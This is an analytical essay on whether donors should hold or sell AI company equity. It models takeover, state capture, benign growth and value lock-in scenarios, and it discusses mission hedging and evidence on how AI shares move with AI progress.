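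State capture fits the pessimistic argument better, because X and M move in opposite directions. If the rulers seize the shares but leave some room for opposition, money for journalists, lawyers and exiles could do a great deal of good when the donor has none. If they let shareholders become rich but block any spending that threatens them, the donor has plenty of money but little political use for it. A donor who fears state capture has reason to spend on preventing it beforehand, or to keep some money in assets and countries that the rulers couldn't reach.

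After value lock-in, money could lose its use either because an excellent settlement left little need for help, or because a settlement permanently excluded some beings from protection, leaving enormous need and no way to meet it. The main exception would be an auction of resources, where money might be most useful to the donors whose shares did best.

### Would abundance end the need for donations?

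In benign multipolar growth, the case for a low M rests mostly on abundance, because a little generosity might then be enough. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times and they gave 1% of it to people abroad, everyone on Earth could have the equivalent of $500,000. Sixteen doublings multiply wealth by about 65,500, so the calculation implies a combined starting fortune of roughly $6 trillion. But the billionaires would have to give the money, and governments would have to let people receive it.

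Whether shares are still useful against poverty depends on how fast poor people's incomes grow. γ, from the interest rate formula, measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If a person's income rises by a factor of k, an extra dollar does 1/k^γ as much good. The table shows how much good a dollar of shares does after rising fiftyfold, compared with a dollar given today.

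| Growth in recipients' incomes | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiftyfold | 1 | 0.02 |
| Twofold | 25 | 12.5 |

If poor people share fully in the growth, holding the shares gains nothing at best and loses almost all of the money's value at worst. New goods might slow the fall in how much extra money benefits people by giving them more worth buying. A participant in *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks new goods have done this in the past, but that extra money has still lost value as people consumed more.

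If the gains go mainly to owners instead, AI shares would pay most when the people a donor wants to help had missed out on those gains, so the shares would be a good hedge for someone who gives to the poor. Caleb Maresca, who also replied to ScienceMon, worries that billions of people could lose their jobs without significant savings, and thinks saving more now could be worthwhile for this reason. Wagner called that unwise because it prepares for one quite specific future and gives up the chance to influence which future arrives.

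Some causes could remain neglected even if every human were rich. Maresca gives the example of animals, which may not benefit from a transition that goes well for people. Rich countries still keep billions of animals in factory farms, so wealth alone doesn't solve the problem. Cheap meat substitutes might solve it without donations, but donors can't count on that.

Digital minds may have even fewer defenders. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* agrees that governments and other rich donors will probably spend more on preventing catastrophes as AI advances, but expects the world to remain wrong about the sentience of digital beings. New money might therefore not reach that cause. If a richer society also creates far more of these beings, the need for donations would grow as the shares rise in value.

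If distant resources can be used, an altruist could have almost unlimited things to buy. In *We need a standard set of community advice*, one participant imagined a donor who wants to create as many happy beings as possible and owns less than 0.01% of the world's wealth. Such a donor could spend everything without noticeably raising prices, so the last dollar would do nearly as much good as the first. The reply was that a dollar still does more good before AGI, when it can reduce the risk of losing the whole future. Both claims can be true, because dollars spent after the transition could all do about the same amount of good, but much less than dollars spent before it.

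The important figure for that donor would be their share of the world's wealth. A participant in the discussion of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* put world wealth at $500 trillion, so someone with $1 million owns two billionths of it. The participant thought good investing could increase that share during the transition. They also thought the argument that altruistic money would be less needed afterwards was "maybe too strong". If people divided 8 billion galaxies in proportion to wealth, two billionths would be 16 galaxies, which could support an enormous number of beings if the donor really received them.

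William MacAskill's case for saving rests partly on a broader version of this point. A reader of Manifund's reply to him explained that MacAskill expects futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in value. Steering towards the best of them could therefore be worth more than preventing extinction, and there would still be plenty to do after avoiding a takeover. The scores in the Forethought note reflect a similar view, since they leave out takeover and still put the expected value of the future at less than a third of that of a nearly ideal one.

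Forethought tentatively concludes that work to improve the future, assuming humans avoid a takeover, has the most leverage if full automation of AI research is more than ten years away. Shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if it comes within about a year, in which case money for this work would probably do the least good. A donor with this goal might therefore do better with assets that are likely to keep their value through a longer wait.

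## How much AI equity would the scenarios justify holding?

A donor doesn't know which of the four outcomes will happen, so a decision to hold AI shares has to account for all of them. One way is to multiply five numbers for each outcome: its probability, the growth of the shares, the fraction of the claim that the donor keeps, the chance that the donor can use the money, and the marginal value of money, with a dollar spent today counting as 1. Adding the four products gives the good that a dollar of shares does on average if the donor holds it through the transition.

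The inputs in this table are illustrative assumptions that no data set or survey supports. Anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

| Outcome | Probability | Growth | Claim kept | Chance of use | Marginal value | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned takeover | 0.20 | Any | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |
| State capture | 0.25 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
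| Benign multipolar growth | 0.40 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.288 |
| Value lock-in | 0.15 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.270 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | | 0.608 |

On these assumptions, spending the dollar today does about 1.6 times as much good as holding it. The shares are still an excellent investment, because a dollar held in them becomes, on average, $6.40 that the donor can use. But $5.76 of that comes from benign multipolar growth, where each dollar does only a twentieth as much good as it does today. If the usable payoff and the marginal value of money were uncorrelated, holding the dollar would do 1.41 times as much good as spending it today. The covariance between them lowers that figure by 0.8.

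With a total below 1, a small donor should sell everything and spend the proceeds. A large donor may run out of good projects before spending everything. For example, a donor might have $10 million in shares, with the good done per dollar spent today falling steadily from 1 unit for the first dollar to 0.4 for the last. This donor should spend about $6.5 million, at which point the next dollar would do only 0.608 units of good, and hold the other $3.5 million.

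### Changing the assumptions

The marginal value of money under benign growth has a large effect on the total and is very hard to estimate. Holding does as much good as spending now if

0.05 + 0.27 + (0.4 × 20 × 0.8 × 0.9) × M = 1

which gives M = 0.68 ÷ 5.76, or about 0.118. A donor who gives to poor people can translate this into incomes. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the recipient's income, M is 0.118 when poor people's incomes have risen about 8.5-fold while the shares have risen twentyfold. A donor who gives to a cause that stays neglected, such as animal welfare, might reasonably use a higher figure.

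Averaging over the possible values of M makes holding look better than using a pessimistic guess does. Someone who thinks M is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2 should use the average, 0.11, which brings the total to 0.95.

Growth matters just as much, because every product except the first rises in proportion to it. Holding breaks even at about 33-fold growth, and at 50-fold growth the total is 1.52. But if 50-fold growth also made donations less necessary, lowering M under benign growth from 0.05 to 0.02, the total would be only 1.09.

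The chance of a takeover has a modest effect on the total. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, puts the risk of human extinction at 25% or more on the present course (Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*). If the probability of takeover is 25% and the probabilities of the other three outcomes shrink in proportion, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.57. If takeover is impossible, the total rises to only 0.76. So even a donor who is sure that humans will keep control should spend now, unless they also disagree with some of the other inputs.

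### Spending that changes the odds

The table treats the probabilities as fixed, but a donor who funds AI safety research or safeguards against coups is trying to change them. Suppose one unit is the good a dollar does today when spent on vaccines, and the donor values the difference between benign growth and a takeover at 1 trillion units. If $10 million in safety grants lowered the chance of a takeover by one in 100,000, the grants would do 10 million units of good, the same as spending the money on vaccines. If they lowered it by one in 10,000, they would do ten times as much good, and holding shares would look far worse than it does in the table.

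A donor who already measures everything against the good done by safety grants has counted this effect, and adding it again would count it twice. The grants would also make the donor's remaining shares more useful, but the gain is tiny, because moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to benign growth adds only 0.007 to the total.

Nobody knows how much a given grant changes the odds that AI goes well, and the answer depends partly on how safety research succeeds. In one of the two cases that Dickens (2022) considers in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, AI goes well only if researchers finish a required amount of safety work in time. An extra grant then helps only if the field would otherwise fall just short. Faster AI progress could make grants less useful by leaving the field too far behind for any donor to close the gap. A donor who believed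 this might prefer assets that rise when AI progress is slow.

In the other possibility, researchers draw ideas from an urn, most promising first, and any idea might be the one they need. If AI arrives soon, they get few draws, so an extra one is more likely to make the difference. If it arrives late, somebody else would probably have found the same idea anyway. Money therefore does more good when AI moves fast, which is the usual reason for mission hedging.

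The required-amount version is less extreme than it looks, because donors don't know how much work is enough, so each grant has some small chance of being decisive. But Dickens is right that the result depends heavily on a donor's beliefs about that amount and about when AI will arrive. He concedes that he basically made up his formulas for the value of money, and that a more accurate version of the urn would weaken the case for hedging.

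### Why a charity might own what it opposes

Charities that fight smoking or climate change face a simpler version of the problem. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) introduced the term "mission hedging" and gave the first formal model of it. In the model, a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking, first chooses its investments. An event then changes both the amount of smoking and the price of tobacco shares. The foundation sees what has happened and spends its whole endowment on its cause.

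Moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes the good that the foundation expects to do, per dollar of endowment, by

E[U]E[rⱼ − rₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ)Cov(U, m) + Cov(U, εⱼ − εₖ)

Here U is the value of one more dollar to the foundation, r is an asset's return, m is the whole stock market's return minus that of a safe asset, β measures how strongly the asset moves with the market, and ε is the part of the asset's return unrelated to the market.

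The first term is the usual benefit of a higher average return. The second matters to a charity whose needs depend on the economy. For example, a charity that trains unemployed people needs the most money in a recession, so it should avoid shares that fall sharply then. The third term is the reason to own tobacco shares. It is positive if the shares rise when smoking increases and a dollar does more good when more people smoke.

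Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good as a problem grows. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or a charity's results may grow in proportion to the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers. If either condition holds and the shares are otherwise as good as the alternatives, the foundation should own more of them than an ordinary investor would.

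That result doesn't show how much more to hold. The fuller model also includes lost donations, the foundation's discomfort, and any help that its investment gives the company. Roth Tran recommends judging each case separately. "This is a specific strategy for specific foundations," Roth Tran told the American Economic Association, adding that it wouldn't suit universities, whose aims are broad.

Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to anyone with money or time to commit, including governments and people choosing a career. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, could own technology shares so that it has more money if automation causes unemployment. Hillebrandt illustrated the principle with a climate charity that has $1 million and faces two equally likely futures. The last two columns of the table show how many years of healthy life the charity adds by spending its profits.

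| Future | Profit, oil shares | Profit, ordinary portfolio | Healthy years per $1,000 | Healthy years, oil shares | Healthy years, ordinary portfolio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild warming | $10,000 | $50,000 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Severe warming | $60,000 | $50,000 | 100 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Average | $35,000 | $50,000 | | 3,050 | 2,750 |

The oil shares earn 30% less on average but do 11% more good. This result depends on a large difference in what money can do, and the example assumes that a dollar achieves ten times as much in the severe case. One reader objected that it is often unclear whether a share will rise or fall when donations become more effective, and that finding a reliable connection may be most of the challenge.

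### Dickens's test of AI shares

Dickens tried to quantify that connection for AI. He asked whether a donor who already owns a poorly diversified investment should move the next dollar into a basket of AI-related shares or into a diversified portfolio enlarged by borrowing. In his main model, the marginal value of money rises in proportion to AI progress.

He set risk aversion at 1.5 in his main list of inputs, though an appendix gives 2. A higher number means extra wealth loses its value faster. He estimated that a simple basket of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, and treated 0.5 as the most a clever investor could achieve. His estimates of how much the pace of progress varies, measured as a standard deviation, ranged from about 4% to 20%.

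The basket of AI shares had an expected return of 7% a year and a standard deviation of 25%. A global portfolio of shares and bonds had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 9%. By borrowing at 2% and holding more shares, a donor could raise the global portfolio's expected return to 12% and its standard deviation to 30%. To match that return, the AI basket would have to do about five percentage points better than usual in a future of fast progress.

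| Standard deviation of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares beat the global portfolio |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible figure |

Dickens also tried a diversified portfolio that favours cheap shares and those with strong recent gains. He expected it to return 19% a year with borrowing, and hedging did worse than this portfolio even on optimistic inputs.

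His other version, which he calls compound-until-AGI, lets the donor's wealth grow until transformative AI arrives at an uncertain date. In this version, moving the next dollar into AI shares as a hedge was the better choice only with absurd inputs, such as a basket with a standard deviation of 300%. This is probably because wealth compounds for many more years if AI arrives late, so a higher steady return matters more than a good result if AI arrives early.

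The finding applies only to the next dollar. Under Dickens's main model, a donor who could rearrange their whole portfolio at once would put 5–24% of their wealth into the hedge. Under the compound-until-AGI model, the figure is 18% on one set of inputs. But under the main model the donor would also borrow enough to hold three to five times their wealth in diversified assets, and Dickens warns against treating these figures as practical limits. *When to diversify?* considers 20% in AI shares plausible for a donor who works only on AI risk, but that estimate uses Dickens's research, so it isn't independent support.

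This comparison depends mostly on borrowing. Dickens writes that almost nobody in his community borrows to invest, and that a donor who can't borrow should probably put the next dollar into the hedge. Borrowing is dangerous for someone who needs the money at a particular time. In his historical figures, an investor who held 1.6 times their wealth in American shares would have lost 96% of that wealth between 1929 and 1932.

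Dickens also assumed that AI shares would only match the rest of the stock market. If they beat it by one percentage point a year, they are a better investment than the global portfolio, even on inputs fairly unfavourable to hedging. They would have to beat the market by ten points a year to be better than the other diversified portfolio. Most altruists who own AI equity expect it to beat the market by far more than one point. Dickens considers buying shares for that reason ordinary profit-seeking, so his result is an argument against buying extra shares as a hedge, but not against buying them because they are underpriced. He estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar.

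### Do AI shares rise when AI advances?

Because Dickens had very little data on AI companies, he looked at 66 industries between 1973 and 2013 and found an average correlation of 0.21 between an industry's revenue and its share returns. When he compared semiconductor shares with AI test scores, the correlation was 0.17, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500. The figures were also unstable. The S&P 500's correlation with AI progress was positive from 2008 to 2021 but negative when he started in 2012.

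In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimated each week how strongly every American share had moved with growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market as a whole. They measured AI use with records of 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Between March 2024 and March 2026, the fifth of shares most exposed to growth in AI use beat the least exposed fifth by 0.6% a week.

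These results don't justify replacing the 0.3 correlation. In the most exposed fifth of shares, a typical burst of AI use went with a weekly gain of 2.9%, and weekly returns had a standard deviation of 7.8%. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation suggests a correlation of roughly 0.37. But the same calculation gives about −0.39 for the least exposed fifth, and random noise over 13 weeks would also produce nearly equal and opposite correlations like these. AI use can also grow because prices fall, without AI becoming much more capable.

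The study is more useful as a warning about which shares to buy. High-technology companies had an average exposure close to zero, while retailers had the highest of any industry. AMD, which makes AI chips, had one of the most negative exposures in the S&P 500. A donor who bought technology shares as a hedge might therefore have had almost no hedge. The most exposed fifth also changed every week, so a donor who bought those shares once and kept them would not have earned the same returns.

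AI progress can make AI shares fall. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), Nvidia's shares fell by 17.0% over a few days because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips. Other news also moved prices in those days, so DeepSeek may not have caused the whole drop. But a donor who held Nvidia shares in order to have more money if AI advanced faster than expected would have had less.

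The market's reaction can also reverse within months. Axios' *The AI trade is back on* (2026) reports that in early 2026 each new announcement from Anthropic seemed to lower share prices in some other industry, but by April an Anthropic release was lifting the stock market. A donor whose plan assumes a fixed correlation should at least check whether the plan would still work if the correlation were zero.

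### Gains that nobody can spend

The foundation in Roth Tran's model always spends its whole endowment after it learns how bad the problem is. This is a reasonable simplification for a tobacco charity, because a rise in smoking doesn't stop the charity from spending its money. But the event that makes AI shares valuable could also halt trading in them, or leave too little time to hire anyone.

Suppose the charity in Hillebrandt's climate example can use its money in the severe case only with probability u. Holding the oil shares then produces an average of 50 + 3,000u years of healthy life, and holding the ordinary portfolio produces 250 + 2,500u. The two are equal when u is 0.4. If u is lower, the charity should choose the ordinary portfolio, even though a usable dollar still does ten times as much good in the severe case as in the mild one. Hillebrandt saw a related danger, that fossil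 fuel shares might keep rising after it was too late to do much about warming.

Dickens's model has a similar gap, because it doesn't allow for shares being seized or cancelled. It also assumes that prices follow a log-normal distribution, a standard choice in finance, under which a price can fall a long way but never reach zero. In the scenario table, by contrast, the donor loses the whole claim in a takeover and 90% of it under state capture.

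Dickens discusses timing outside his formulas. He writes that a hedge could pay very well if AI progress suddenly sped up, but only if this happened long enough before AGI for donors to collect their gains and turn them into research. That requires a slow takeoff, in which AI takes years rather than weeks or months to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Dickens put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%. If he is right, his model most overstates how much research the gains could fund in the futures where AI shares rise most.

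### Spreading across companies, countries and dates

The twentyfold growth in the scenario table is an average across AI companies. One company might grow a hundredfold while four others fail, which gives the same average. If the good done were proportional to the money donated, a donor who held any one of the five could expect to do as much good as one who held all of them. But if it rises with the square root of money, because the best projects are funded first, and the original stake would do 1 unit of good, then a one-in-five chance of a hundredfold gain does 2 units on average, while a certain twentyfold gain does about 4.5. Diversification therefore matters most to large donors, who are more likely to run out of the best projects to fund.

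The same event can affect AI companies very differently. After another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was released in July 2026, Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab that sold competing models, lost 35.1% of its value in two days, according to Taboga. Over the same two days, Nvidia lost 4.6% and Alphabet, which owns Google, lost 6.5%, while Xiaomi, which has an AI lab but mainly sells phones and other devices, gained 3.9%. Someone with equal amounts in all four would have lost about 11%.

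Owning many AI companies gives much less protection against a general crash. *AI stocks could crash* points out that such a crash would probably come when other shares, especially speculative ones, were falling too. An ordinary American index fund may not offer much protection either, since the US stock market has become increasingly dependent on AI (Morningstar, 2026). A donor who wants money after a crash needs some cash or bonds.

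Spreading shares and accounts across countries mainly helps with state capture. If a donor kept some of them abroad, the fraction of the claim that survived might rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chance of using it from 0.2 to 0.5. The product for state capture would then rise from 0.05 to 0.375, and the total from 0.61 to 0.93. But a donor who had to choose slower-growing companies to get this protection could lose most of the benefit. If growth fell from twentyfold to fifteenfold in every outcome, the total would be only 0.70. Foreign shares would also help little if the rulers could order the donor to hand them over, or if the country that captured AI came to dominate the others.

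The date of sale can change the answer most, because the scenario table compares only spending today with holding through the transition. Suppose shares worth $1 today would sell for $2 on average in the last year before the transition, when a dollar still does 0.8 units of good. Selling and spending then would do 1.6 units of good, compared with 1 from spending today and 0.608 from holding through the transition. A donor who aims for that year and misses it still has the 0.608, so waiting beats spending today if the chance of selling and spending in time is above about 40%.

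An earlier sale is safer. If the shares first reach $1.50 while a dollar still does 0.9 units of good, selling everything at that point does 1.35 units. That is better on average than waiting if the chance of making the later sale is below about 75%, but few donors could estimate that chance confidently. A donor who sold half at $1.50 would do 1.48 units of good if the later sale worked and 0.98 if it didn't, nearly as much as spending the whole dollar today.
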